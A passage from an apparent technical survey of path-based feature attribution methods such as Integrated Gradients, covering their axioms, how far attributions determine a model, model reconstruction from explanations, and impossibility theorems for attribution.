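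Resetting the top-ranked variants one by one lowered the model's output faster with the ranking from the path through real data than with IG's ranking (area under the deletion curve 0.39 against 0.48, where lower is better). A version of SHAP that fills in missing variants from observed genotypes also scored 0.39. It uses no path, so the improvement over IG may come more from the real data than from the path.

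### Other ways to divide the straight line

Two recent methods evaluate the model on the same straight line as IG but divide the output change differently. The fixed-path uniqueness theorem does not rule them out, because both violate the version of the dummy axiom it assumes.

Myana and colleagues start from the observation that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its attribution map drastically. At each point of the path they divide the change in output among the features with positive weights that sum to 1:

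$$A_i = \int w_i\,dF, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$. Among all weightings that keep the average squared gradient above some threshold, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it is as even as possible. The temperature $\tau$ controls how even. They recommend $\tau = 3$.

Completeness holds because the weights sum to 1. Linearity fails because multiplying the model by 10 changes the weights. Dummy fails because the weights are never zero, so an unused third feature added to the running example gets about 0.26 of the one unit being attributed when $\tau = 3$. Opposing effects also disappear. For example, the attributions for $x_1 - x_2$ at $(1,1)$ are $(0,0)$ because the output never changes along the line.

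Myana and colleagues report stability about 47 times better than the next-best method on average, and object localization about 24% better, with little change in tests that remove or restore pixels. The stability figure needs some caution because a very high temperature would give every pixel the same share, making the map almost perfectly stable but useless. Absolute measures of change also favour methods with small attributions. On a ResNet101 network, the method was over 100 times more stable than the runner-up by an absolute measure and about 12 times by a relative one. They also warn that low noise does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

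*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) passes credit back from effects to causes. The user supplies a causal graph of the features, and a second model learns to predict each feature from its direct causes. The chain rule then splits each feature's movement into a part explained by its causes and a remainder. Credit for the first part goes to the causes, and credit for the remainder stays with the feature. In the running example, suppose each unit of feature 1 causes half a unit of feature 2. Feature 1 then gets half of feature 2's 1/3 in addition to its own 2/3, so the attributions are $(5/6, 1/6)$.

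The method violates Dummy by design. The model $G = x_2$ never uses feature 1, but with this graph its attributions are $(1/2,1/2)$. Linearity and implementation invariance hold if the graph and the second model stay fixed. On synthetic data, the method ranked the features at the top of the graph almost exactly by their true causal effects, although it had access to the true causal mechanisms. On cells treated with interferon, it ranked the regulatory genes behind the response higher than IG did, but IG was better at finding the genes whose activity had changed most. Removing or reversing edges of the graph made the results worse, while adding spurious edges did little harm.

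In the table, "no" means that the axiom fails for some model. All the methods satisfy completeness, apart from reconstruction and numerical error.

| Method | What guides the path or the division | Linearity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Non-decreasing positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | The model's gradients | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geodesics in the model's metric | The model's gradients | No | Yes | Yes | No |
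| Blur IG, Spectral IG | The image | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manifold and transport paths | A separate generative model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paths through observed genotypes | The cohort and the embedding | Yes, for a fixed embedding | Yes | No | No |
| Entropy-regularized weights | The model's gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal IG | A causal graph | Yes, for a fixed graph | No | Yes, for a fixed graph | No |

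### A different question

One reply to this complaint is that attributions along a curved path measure something different from IG's, rather than correcting them. IG divides among the features the output change that occurs when they all move in proportion, while a path through observed or plausible inputs divides the change that occurs during a particular transition. Michiels and colleagues accept this about their own method, which they call "true to the data rather than to the model" and do not recommend for debugging.

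Whether the extra term $2(x_2 - x_1^2)^2$ should affect the attributions depends on what the model is used for. A scientist studying data that always lie on the curve can use the path along the curve, where the term has no effect. Calling the gradients off the curve "noise" assumes this kind of use. An engineer who expects inputs from elsewhere needs to know about the term, and IG's change from $(2/3,1/3)$ to $(0,1)$ is a sign that it is there.

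The reply is most convincing when the transition actually happened. If a patient has had a scan every year, the successive measurements give a real path, and the attributions along it describe how the model's risk estimate changed over those years. Few of the methods above are based on such a record. Photographs do not form by gradual sharpening, or by gaining their singular components in order of size. For these paths, "plausible" means only that the intermediate images look reasonable, and it is harder to say what the attributions explain. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask authors to report the path along with the result. They add that attributions are not causal effects without further assumptions about how the data arose, and a realistic path does not supply those assumptions.

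When the purpose of the attribution doesn't determine the path, it makes sense to compute attributions along two paths with the same endpoints. If the attributions differ, then by Green's theorem the model has interactions between features in the region between the paths, and the size of the difference is the net interaction there. If they agree, the choice between the two paths did not matter for that input, although positive and negative interactions may have cancelled.

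## When attributions determine the model up to a constant

For a smooth model, an input and a baseline, IG gives exactly one attribution. Conversely, we can ask which models could have produced a given set of attributions. We can never tell from attributions whether a constant has been added to the model, because every path method assigns zero attribution to a constant. How much else about the model is undetermined depends on how many attributions we know.

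| What we know | What it determines | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| One attribution, for one input and one baseline | One number per feature | Any model with zero attributions can be added |
| Cumulative attributions along one path | $F$ on the path, up to a constant | Everything off the path |
| All features' attributions at every input, for one baseline | $F$ everywhere, up to a constant | A constant |
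| One feature's IG at every input, for one baseline | The partial derivative for that feature | Any function of the other features |

Apart from results credited to named papers, what follows consists of short derivations from the definition of a path method.

### One input and one baseline

The running example $F$ and the linear model $G = (2x_1 + x_2)/3$ get the same attributions at $(1,1)$ from $(0,0)$, so by linearity $F - G$ gets zero for both features. A linear rule's *null space* is the set of models for which it gives every feature zero. Two models get the same attributions exactly when their difference lies in this space. We can therefore add any multiple of $F - G$ to $F$ without changing the attributions at $(1,1)$. Adding $300(F - G)$ lowers the output at $(1,0)$ from 0 to $-200$.

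The null space is very large. If any model $H$ has attributions $(a_1, a_2)$ at $(1,1)$, then $H - a_1x_1 - a_2x_2$ has attributions $(0,0)$ there. So one attribution determines one linear model, up to a constant, and contains no information about how $H$ differs from it.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the size of the null space as a defect of linearity. The paper studies the Shapley value, not path methods. A game with $n$ players assigns a utility to each of the $2^n$ possible teams, and the Shapley value reduces these utilities to $n$ numbers, one per player. Its null space therefore has $2^n - n$ dimensions, which is over a million for 20 players.

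They want to rank the players, and they score a ranking by adding players to the team in that order and summing the team's utility after each addition. This score is called inclusion AUC. They prove that, for three or more players, the possible rankings can be split into at least two groups such that we can change any game to put all its best rankings in whichever group we choose, without changing its Shapley value.

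For example, suppose a game has three players, and we add $c$ to the utility of player 1 alone and to the utility of players 2 and 3 together. Player 1 gains $c/3$ from being worth more alone and loses $c/3$ from adding less to the other two. The changes for players 2 and 3 cancel as well. But a ranking gains the extra $c$ only if player 1 comes first or last. The best rankings therefore never put player 1 in the middle if $c$ is large and positive, and always do if it is large and negative. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues rely on the same null space.

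As an alternative, Li and colleagues fit an additive function, a constant plus one number per player, to the utilities of all teams, and use the fitted numbers as attributions. Least squares gives a linear rule, the Banzhaf value. Minimizing other powers of the error gives nonlinear rules, which also lack completeness. In tests on tree models for 12 datasets, a nonlinear method had the best average inclusion AUC on ten, though on one of those ten the scores were 3.38 and 3.37.

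That is some evidence for nonlinear rules when only the ranking matters, but it does not make the game recoverable from its attributions. Any continuous rule, linear or not, that maps $2^n$ independent numbers to $n$ gives some different games the same result. If the rule is linear, the changes that leave the attributions unchanged are also the same for every game. Similarly, replacing IG with a nonlinear method would still leave infinitely many models that fit a single attribution.

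### Cumulative attributions along one path

Computing a path attribution involves adding up contributions from the baseline to the input, so we could keep the running totals. The cumulative attribution of feature $i$ up to the point $\gamma(s)$ is

$$C_i(s) = \int_0^s \gamma_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,dt .$$

Completeness holds for the part of the path travelled so far, so $\sum_i C_i(s) = F(\gamma(s)) - F(x')$. This gives $F$ at every point of the path, up to the constant $F(x')$. Differentiating a single running total gives

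$$C_i'(s) = \gamma_i'(s)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(s)),$$

and dividing by $\gamma_i'(s)$ gives the partial derivative wherever feature $i$ is moving.

On the straight line in the running example, the cumulative attributions are $\tfrac{2}{3}s^3$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}s^3$. They sum to $s^3$, which is $F(s,s)$, and their derivatives $2s^2$ and $s^2$ are the two partial derivatives at $(s,s)$. For the linear model $G$ the cumulative attributions are $\tfrac{2}{3}s$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}s$, so they differ from those of $F$ even though the final attributions are the same. If the path changes feature 1 first instead, we learn nothing about its partial derivative on the second leg, where feature 1 is constant.

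The cumulative attributions along a path do not determine the model's output at any point off the path. The term $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and its gradient are zero on the diagonal, so we can add any multiple of the term to the model without changing the cumulative attributions there. Adding $100(x_1-x_2)^2$ changes the output at $(1,0)$ from 0 to 100.

Cumulative attributions can also be the same for a model with an interaction and a model without one. On the diagonal, $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1^3 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2^3$ has the same cumulative attributions as $x_1^2x_2$, but it has no interaction. We can construct such a model for any path along which every feature keeps moving in one direction. Each feature's value then determines the position along the path, so we can write its cumulative attribution as a function of that feature alone and add these functions together. Cumulative attributions along one such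 path can therefore never establish that a model contains an interaction. When feature 1's effect grows along the path, we cannot tell whether feature 1 or feature 2 is responsible.

### Every input, one baseline

For IG, the cumulative attribution up to an intermediate point is simply the attribution of that point with the same baseline, because the line to it is the first part of the line to $x$. Knowing IG at every input therefore amounts to knowing the cumulative attributions along every straight line from the baseline. Completeness then gives

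$$F(x) = F(x') + \sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x)$$

for every $x$, where $A_i(x)$ is feature $i$'s attribution at $x$. In the running example, the attributions at $(x_1, x_2)$ are $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1^2x_2$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}x_1^2x_2$, which sum to $x_1^2x_2$. Two models with the same attributions at every input can differ only by a constant, and one output of the model settles that. Fixing the input and varying the baseline over all possible values works equally well.

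This is a real uniqueness result, but it gives no reason to use IG. A rule that credits all of $F(x) - F(x')$ to feature 1 and zero to every other feature also satisfies completeness, so its attributions determine $F$ up to a constant too, yet it is useless as an explanation. The sum of the attributions is enough to determine $F$ up to a constant, however badly the rule divides that sum among the features.

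The argument works only if every input has the same baseline. Suppose instead that the baseline for each image is a uniform grey image with the same average brightness. A model that depends only on average brightness then gives each image the same output as its baseline, so the attributions for each image sum to zero, and we cannot distinguish the model from a constant using these sums alone.

### One feature's attributions at every input

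To learn more about IG specifically, suppose we know the attribution of only one feature, but at every input. Completeness is no help because the other terms of the sum are missing. Instead, we can move the input a little further from the baseline along the same line and see how the attribution changes. For the input $x' + s(x - x')$, the attribution is

$$A_i\big(x' + s(x-x')\big) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^s \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt .$$

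Differentiate both sides with respect to $s$ and set $s = 1$. The chain rule gives the left side, and the right side is the integrand at the end of the line:

$$(x - x')\cdot\nabla A_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

In the running example $A_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1^2x_2$, and the left side is $\tfrac{4}{3}x_1^2x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_1^2x_2 = 2x_1^2x_2$. Dividing by $x_1$ gives $2x_1x_2$, which is $\partial F/\partial x_1$. Integrating over $x_1$ gives $F = x_1^2x_2 + h(x_2)$, where $h$ can be any function of feature 2. The division fails where feature $i$ equals its baseline value, but if the partial derivative is continuous, its values nearby determine its value there.

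The formula also gives a way to estimate the gradient at an input from two IG attributions on the same line. IG is about $(0.6667, 0.3333)$ at $(1,1)$ and $(0.6869, 0.3434)$ at $(1.01, 1.01)$. Dividing the differences by 0.01 gives $(2.02, 1.01)$, close to the true gradient of $(2,1)$. The division also multiplies any numerical error in the attributions by 100.

Lundstrom and colleagues proved that if a rule satisfies linearity and dummy, and the model has a gradient throughout the box, then feature $i$'s attribution depends only on the input, the baseline and $\partial F/\partial x_i$. This follows because if $F$ and $G$ have the same partial derivative with respect to feature $i$, then $F - G$ does not depend on that feature, so dummy gives it zero attribution and linearity makes the attributions for $F$ and $G$ equal. A feature's attribution therefore contains no information about the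 model beyond that feature's partial derivative. For IG, the derivation above shows that the attributions at all inputs together determine that partial derivative.

Other rules that satisfy the lemma's assumptions may lose some of it. If feature 1 always moves first from $(0,0)$, its attribution is $F(x_1, 0) - F(0,0)$. In the running example that is zero at every input, just as it would be if the model ignored feature 1. The Shapley value does better. With two features and the same baseline, one can check that

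$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial x_1}(x_1,x_2) - \frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial x_1}(x_1,0),$$

where $\phi_1$ is feature 1's Shapley value. So IG is not the only method that allows this recovery.

With $n$ features, knowing the IG attributions for all but one determines the model only up to a function of the remaining feature. Knowing all $n$ gives more information than we need, so we can check whether the attributions are consistent with a smooth model. Suppose we are told that an unknown smooth model has IG attributions $(\tfrac12x_1^2x_2, \tfrac12x_1^2x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. The formula gives partial derivatives $\tfrac32x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac32x_1^2$. The derivative of the first with respect to $x_2$ is $\tfrac32x_1$, while the derivative of the second with respect to $x_1$ is $3x_1$. These would be equal for a smooth model, so no smooth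 model has these IG attributions. They are the Shapley values of $x_1^2x_2$.

### Conditions on the model

These results require that integrating the derivative recovers the change in the function, which continuity alone does not guarantee. The standard counterexample is the Cantor function on $[0,1]$. It equals $1/2$ on the middle third of the interval, $1/4$ and $3/4$ on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. It is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but the intervals where it is flat have total length 1, so its derivative is zero except on a set of length zero. IG with baseline 0 therefore gives an attribution of zero at every input in $[0,1]$, as it would for a constant function, even though the output rises by 1 between 0 and 1.

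Requiring *absolute continuity* along the path excludes this. It means that the total change over any collection of separate intervals shrinks to zero as their total length does. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for continuous models whose partial derivatives are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, and the Cantor function seems to meet that condition. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the theorem for line integrals to continuous, piecewise differentiable models. This is safe if the path does not run along a boundary between pieces and crosses finitely many of them, whereas the Cantor function has infinitely many.

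Ordinary networks avoid this problem because they are absolutely continuous along every path. Linear layers, ReLUs, sigmoids and max-pooling all have bounded slopes on a bounded region, and so do networks built from them. A decision tree, however, jumps at its thresholds and is flat between them, so IG gives zero for every feature wherever it is defined, and the attributions determine nothing about the tree.

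The partial derivatives must also exist along the path. They do not exist for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, but software still returns attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that the maximum can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$. If the software takes the derivative of ReLU at 0 to be 0, as is common, this form gives the attributions $(0,1)$ at $(1,1)$, while the equivalent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ gives $(1,0)$. Implementation invariance therefore fails in practice at such an input, because of how the software handles the derivative rather than how IG is defined.

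Isolated failures like this do little to prevent the recovery of $F$. The kinks of a ReLU network have zero volume, so almost every straight line from a given baseline overlaps them only in a set of zero length. IG is therefore defined at almost every input, and the values of $F$ at the remaining inputs follow by continuity. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and positive inputs, the attributions are $(x_1, 0)$ below the diagonal and $(0, x_2)$ above it. They sum to the maximum everywhere off the diagonal, and continuity determines the values on it.

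Finally, the inputs must form a connected region. Suppose a lender scores new and existing customers with separate networks and uses a separate baseline for each group. Adding 10 points to every existing customer's score changes no attribution, so the attributions leave one unknown constant per group. Recovering $F$ from one feature's attributions also requires that we can vary that feature across its whole range without leaving the region. Otherwise the unknown function of the other features may differ from one piece to the next. A box satisfies all these conditions.

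### The function, the weights and the classifier

Under implementation invariance, attributions depend only on the function $F$, so recovering $F$ from them does not recover the network's weights. For example, $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ are the same function with different weights, and reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training may end at either of two such sets of weights, depending on where it started, and they think attributions should not reflect the difference.

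With classifiers there is an ambiguity in the other direction. A classifier usually computes a score called a *logit* for each class, then converts the logits $f_1, \ldots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_1} + \cdots + e^{f_C}} .$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$. The predicted probabilities and training loss stay the same, but the gradient of $g$ is added to the gradient of every logit. Since $g$ can be any function, the logit gradients are arbitrary.

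IG inherits the problem. Take a classifier with two classes and the logits $x_1^2x_2$ and 0, and explain the first logit at $(1,1)$ from $(0,0)$:

| Added to both logits | First logit | IG of the first logit | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $x_1^2x_2$ | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.73 |
| $5x_2$ | $x_1^2x_2 + 5x_2$ | (0.67, 5.33) | 0.73 |
| $-x_1^2x_2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.73 |

The three classifiers give the same probabilities at every input. Implementation invariance does not apply, because their logits are different functions. The IG attributions at all inputs determine each logit up to a constant, whereas the probabilities determine the logits only up to a function of the input added to all of them.

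Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless, and advise against explanation tools based on them. IG can easily avoid the problem by explaining a quantity that the shift doesn't affect. The difference between the two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, has attributions $(0.67, 0.33)$ in every row. The probability itself is also unaffected, and has attributions of about $(0.15, 0.08)$. The 2017 definition of IG assumed a model with outputs between 0 and 1, so it already allowed for explaining probabilities.

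The shift does not explain why the gradients of trained networks often look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as an implicit model of what images of its class look like, and that its gradient reflects this model more than the classification. They trained versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with extra loss terms that made the implicit model better or worse. They then used each version's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels for the ordinary classifier, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how well the classifier still performed. Gradients from networks with a better implicit model identified irrelevant pixels better than the ordinary classifier's own gradients did. This fits their explanation, but smoother gradients might also be better at finding plain background, whatever makes them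 smooth.

Their appendix gives a reason for caution even when the loss itself is the output. Adding a small, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its values but can change its gradients greatly. Integration limits the effect of a ripple in one feature, since adding $\varepsilon\sin(mx_1)$ can change IG by at most $2\varepsilon$, but a ripple that involves two features can change IG far more. Adding $0.01\sin(1000(x_1-x_2))$ to the running example changes no output by more than 0.01, but it changes the attributions at $(1,1)$ from $(0.67, 0.33)$ to $(10.67, -9.67)$. An accurate copy of the model therefore does not guarantee accurate attributions. Accurate attributions at all inputs do guarantee an accurate copy, because if each attribution is within $\delta$ of its true value, the recovered $F(x) - F(x')$ is within $n\delta$ of its true value.

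### Reconstructing models from explanations

Someone who wants to copy a model cannot query every input, but may know what kind of model it is. A single IG attribution generally fits infinitely many models, but if we know the model is linear and every feature differs from its baseline value, one attribution gives all its coefficients.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, carried this much further for services that return gradients as explanations. They consider a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons, no biases and $d$ inputs,

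$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^h w_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_j \cdot x),$$

where the vectors $a_j$ are linearly independent, so $h$ can be at most $d$. The gradient of such a network is constant except where a neuron switches on or off. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random line through the input space and use binary search to find the points where the gradient changes.
2. Subtract the gradients on either side of each change. The difference is $w_ja_j$ for the neuron that switched, up to its sign.
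3. Query the outputs at $2h$ suitable points and solve a system of linear equations for the missing signs.

The number of queries grows like $h\log h$ and does not depend on $d$. Without gradients, any method needs on the order of $dh$ queries, because each query returns one number and the network has $dh + h$ parameters. With high probability, the algorithm recovers the function exactly, but not the original weights.

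The theorem also covers IG for these networks. Without biases, the gradient is constant along a line from the origin, so IG with a zero baseline equals the gradient at the input times the input. We can divide by the feature values to get the gradient, and the attributions sum to the output because $F(0) = 0$. A service that returned only IG attributions would therefore reveal the function just as quickly. With biases, the gradient can change along the line, and recovering each gradient would take two attributions and the approximation described above.

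In experiments on larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using outputs alone. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. Gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold for two deeper networks, and made almost no difference when the team used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11 network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, revealed as much about the model as the raw gradient.

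They measured accuracy on the true labels. Two classifiers can both be 95% accurate and make different mistakes, so these figures show that the copy learned the task, but not that it matches $F$. A query that includes a gradient also returns far more numbers, at least 784 for each digit image, so using fewer queries does not necessarily mean using less information.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, survey 13 studies that use explanations to copy models. One method, MEGEX, needs no real images because it trains a generator to produce the queries. On CIFAR-10 it reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a version without explanations took 20 million. When the service returned IG or SmoothGrad instead of raw gradients, MEGEX still benefited on two simpler image datasets but did less well on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues infer that the benefit depends on how much of the gradient's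 training signal the explanation preserves. IG averages gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so it is unsurprisingly a poor substitute for the gradient at the input itself.

They also require a fair comparison, in which the attacker has the same data, queries and outputs with and without the explanation. This matters particularly for methods that satisfy completeness, because an attacker who can already see the model's outputs learns nothing from the sum of the attributions. Any advantage must come from how the method divides that sum among the features.

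Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, made such a comparison for Autolycus, an attack on models of tabular data that creates new queries by changing the features LIME or SHAP ranks highest. Over six datasets and five types of model, choosing features by these rankings was no better on the whole than choosing them at random. LIME did help by supplying thresholds at which to change a feature, and these raised agreement with the original model by up to 41 percentage points. But by default those thresholds are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker can estimate them from similar data without any explanation. Magara and colleagues do not extend these findings to neural networks or to other explanation methods. Every recovery in this section also depends on the sizes of the attributions, which a ranking omits.

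## What one attribution shows about the model near an input

Attributions at every input determine a model up to a constant, but a person who receives an explanation usually has the attribution at only one input. A loan applicant whose income has a positive attribution may want to know whether earning slightly more would raise the score further. An engineer who sees a near-zero attribution for a watermark may conclude that the classifier ignores it. Both want to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, last revised January 2024) proves that for a broad class of models, no complete and linear attribution method can guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

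### The task as a test

Each question is a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves within a distance $\delta$ of the feature's current value. In the *recourse* task, where someone wants to change a decision by changing a feature, the output either falls or rises as the feature increases. In the *spurious features* task, the output is either constant in the feature or varies by a noticeable amount. A test takes the attribution and returns the probability of choosing the second hypothesis.

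*Specificity* is the probability that the test keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that it chooses the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. If we ignore the attribution and choose the second hypothesis with probability $q$, the specificity is $1-q$ and the sensitivity is $q$, so they sum to 1. A useful test should do better, but the theorem rules this out:

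$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The theorem needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. The baseline must have some weight outside the neighbourhood, which for a single baseline means lying outside it. The class of models must also contain piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks does.

### Bending the model

With one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $F(x) - F(x')$. This depends on the output at two points and not on what the model does just beside $x$. Take the baseline 0, the input 1 and the neighbourhood from 0.9 to 1.1, and compare three models:

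| Model | Slope near the input | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 - \tfrac{17}{3}x + \tfrac{20}{3}\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9)$ | 1 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| $6 - \tfrac{50}{9}x + \tfrac{50}{9}\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9)$ | 0 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| $6 - \tfrac{49}{9}x + \tfrac{40}{9}\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9)$ | −1 | 6 | 1 | −5 |

We can get any attribution $c$, not just $-5$, whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood, as long as its output at 1 is 1. We set the output at 0 to $1-c$ and connect it to the output at the edge of the neighbourhood with a straight line.

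The theorem follows because a test receives $-5$ for all three models and so returns the same probability $h$ each time. In the recourse task, it is right about the falling model with probability $1-h$ and about the rising model with probability $h$. Specificity is therefore at most $1-h$ and sensitivity at most $h$. Comparing the flat model with the rising one gives the same result for the spurious features task. Giving the test the outputs at the input and the baseline would not help, because those are also the same for all three models.

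For models with more features, we can add up one-feature functions $f_j(x_j)$ and change only the function for the feature we are interested in. Bilodeau and colleagues define linearity so that each feature in such a sum gets the attribution its own function would get alone, $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x_j')$. If the method averages over a distribution of baselines, raising $f_j$ by $k$ on a region outside the neighbourhood that contains a fraction $p$ of the baselines lowers the attribution by $pk$. So even if $p$ is small, we can change the attribution as much as we need by making $k$ large enough.

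These models contain no interactions between features, so every path gives the same attributions, and choosing a better path cannot avoid the problem. The theorem also covers Guided IG, which is not linear in general but agrees with IG on sums of one-feature functions.

### Signs, zeros and gradients

In the running example, the attributions $(2/3, 1/3)$ and the gradient $(2, 1)$ at the input have the same signs. Adding $5x_1(1-x_1)$ to the model doesn't change the attributions, because this term involves only feature 1 and is zero at both the baseline and the input. But it lowers the slope for feature 1 at $(1,1)$ from 2 to $-3$, so raising the feature slightly now lowers the output, even though its attribution is still positive.

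Subtracting $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1$ from the original model instead gives feature 1 an attribution of zero, although the modified model's slope in $x_1$ at the input is $4/3$. So a zero attribution does not show that the model is insensitive to a feature near the input. A feature can also have a large attribution where the model is insensitive to it. For example, the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ gets an attribution of 1 at $x = 2$, where the output is flat.

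The plain gradient is enough to answer these questions in a small enough neighbourhood. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not complete. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how quickly the slope can change. If a feature's slope is $g$ and can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, it keeps its sign for a distance of at least $|g|/\beta$. With feature 2 fixed at 1 in the running example, feature 1's slope is $2x_1$, so $g = 2$ at the input $x_1 = 1$, and $\beta = 2$. The slope therefore stays positive within a distance of 1 from the input, and it reaches zero at $x_1 = 0$.

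Even simple models can produce these failures. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, Bilodeau and colleagues find that the attribution has the wrong sign with probability between 0.25 and 0.5. The same range appears in a simple case where the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and $a$ is drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1. The attribution is $a - 1$, which is always negative, while the slope at the input is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/n$. The signs therefore disagree with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/n)$, which is 0.25 for $n = 2$, 0.45 for $n = 10$, and approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows.

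Their proof assumes a baseline with a mean of zero, which the proposition does not mention. If we instead move the baseline to 0.5 in the version above, the attribution for $n = 2$ is $0.75a - 0.5$, which disagrees with the slope only when $a$ is between $1/2$ and $2/3$. This has a probability of about 0.08. IG's average slope resembles the slope at the input more closely when the baseline is nearby.

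### Trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead for networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset and examined 20 test examples, using SHAP and IG with two baselines. For the recourse task, they compared the attributions with whether the network's output rose or fell near the example, and for the spurious features task, with whether the output was flat or varied.

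The tests' sensitivity and specificity were close to those of random guessing. Accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but only because one answer was more common, and a guesser who knew the proportions would have done as well. I think these results matter more in practice than the theorem, because nobody built the networks to be misleading.

 They are also results of their time, from networks trained by 2024 and from two tasks with fixed definitions.

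*Signal or noise?*, a later study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. All of them classified well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. Even for recognizing a normal heart rhythm, where only a few segments of the signal should matter, it was 0.57. The study cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect better agreement, but that axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function, and equally accurate networks may compute different ones. Low correlations would be expected if attributions depend on parts of the model that the training data barely constrain. The study did not check the maps against the networks' local behaviour, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier experiments.

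*Explainable AI needs formalization* warns against a different inference, from the attribution to the data. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so IG gives the second sensor a non-zero attribution whenever its reading differs from the baseline, even though that reading has no statistical association with the signal. The attribution correctly shows that the model uses the second sensor, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the sensor's reading predicts the signal by itself.

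### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, we can draw random values from the neighbourhood and see whether the output changes. If the model is constant there, we never see a change, so specificity is 1. If it varies, and there is a limit on how steep it can be, the change cannot be confined to an arbitrarily narrow spike. It must occupy at least some fraction $p$ of the neighbourhood, and

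$$\text{sensitivity} \ge 1 - (1-p)^n$$

for $n$ random values. With $p = 0.4$, five runs of the model detect the change with a probability of at least 92%. This is far cheaper than IG, which typically needs dozens or hundreds of gradient evaluations, although IG covers all the features at once.

The number of runs needed rises steeply if several features change together. If the change occupies 40% of the range in each of ten directions, it fills only $0.4^{10}$ of the neighbourhood, about one part in 10,000. Detecting it with 90% probability takes about $\ln(10)/0.4^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ runs, close to the paper's figure of roughly 20,000. This assumes the region of change lies entirely inside the neighbourhood. If it is centred on a corner, half its width is cut off in every direction, and the number of runs rises by a factor of $2^{10}$ to more than 22 million. Direct queries therefore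 work well for questions about one or a few features, but not for questions about thousands of pixels changing in arbitrary combinations.

### Knowing more about the model

Trained networks are not arbitrary, and training may only rarely produce the bends in the table above, even though they are valid ReLU networks. This helps a user get around the theorem only if they know which restriction holds for trained networks and that restriction excludes the misleading models.

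Günther, Szabados and colleagues make this dependence explicit in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They start with the class of models that the user considers possible. Seeing the output for an input eliminates some of these models, and a useful explanation should eliminate more. They call an explanation informative if, on a random finite sample of other inputs, there is a positive probability that it rules out some combination of predictions that the output alone allowed.

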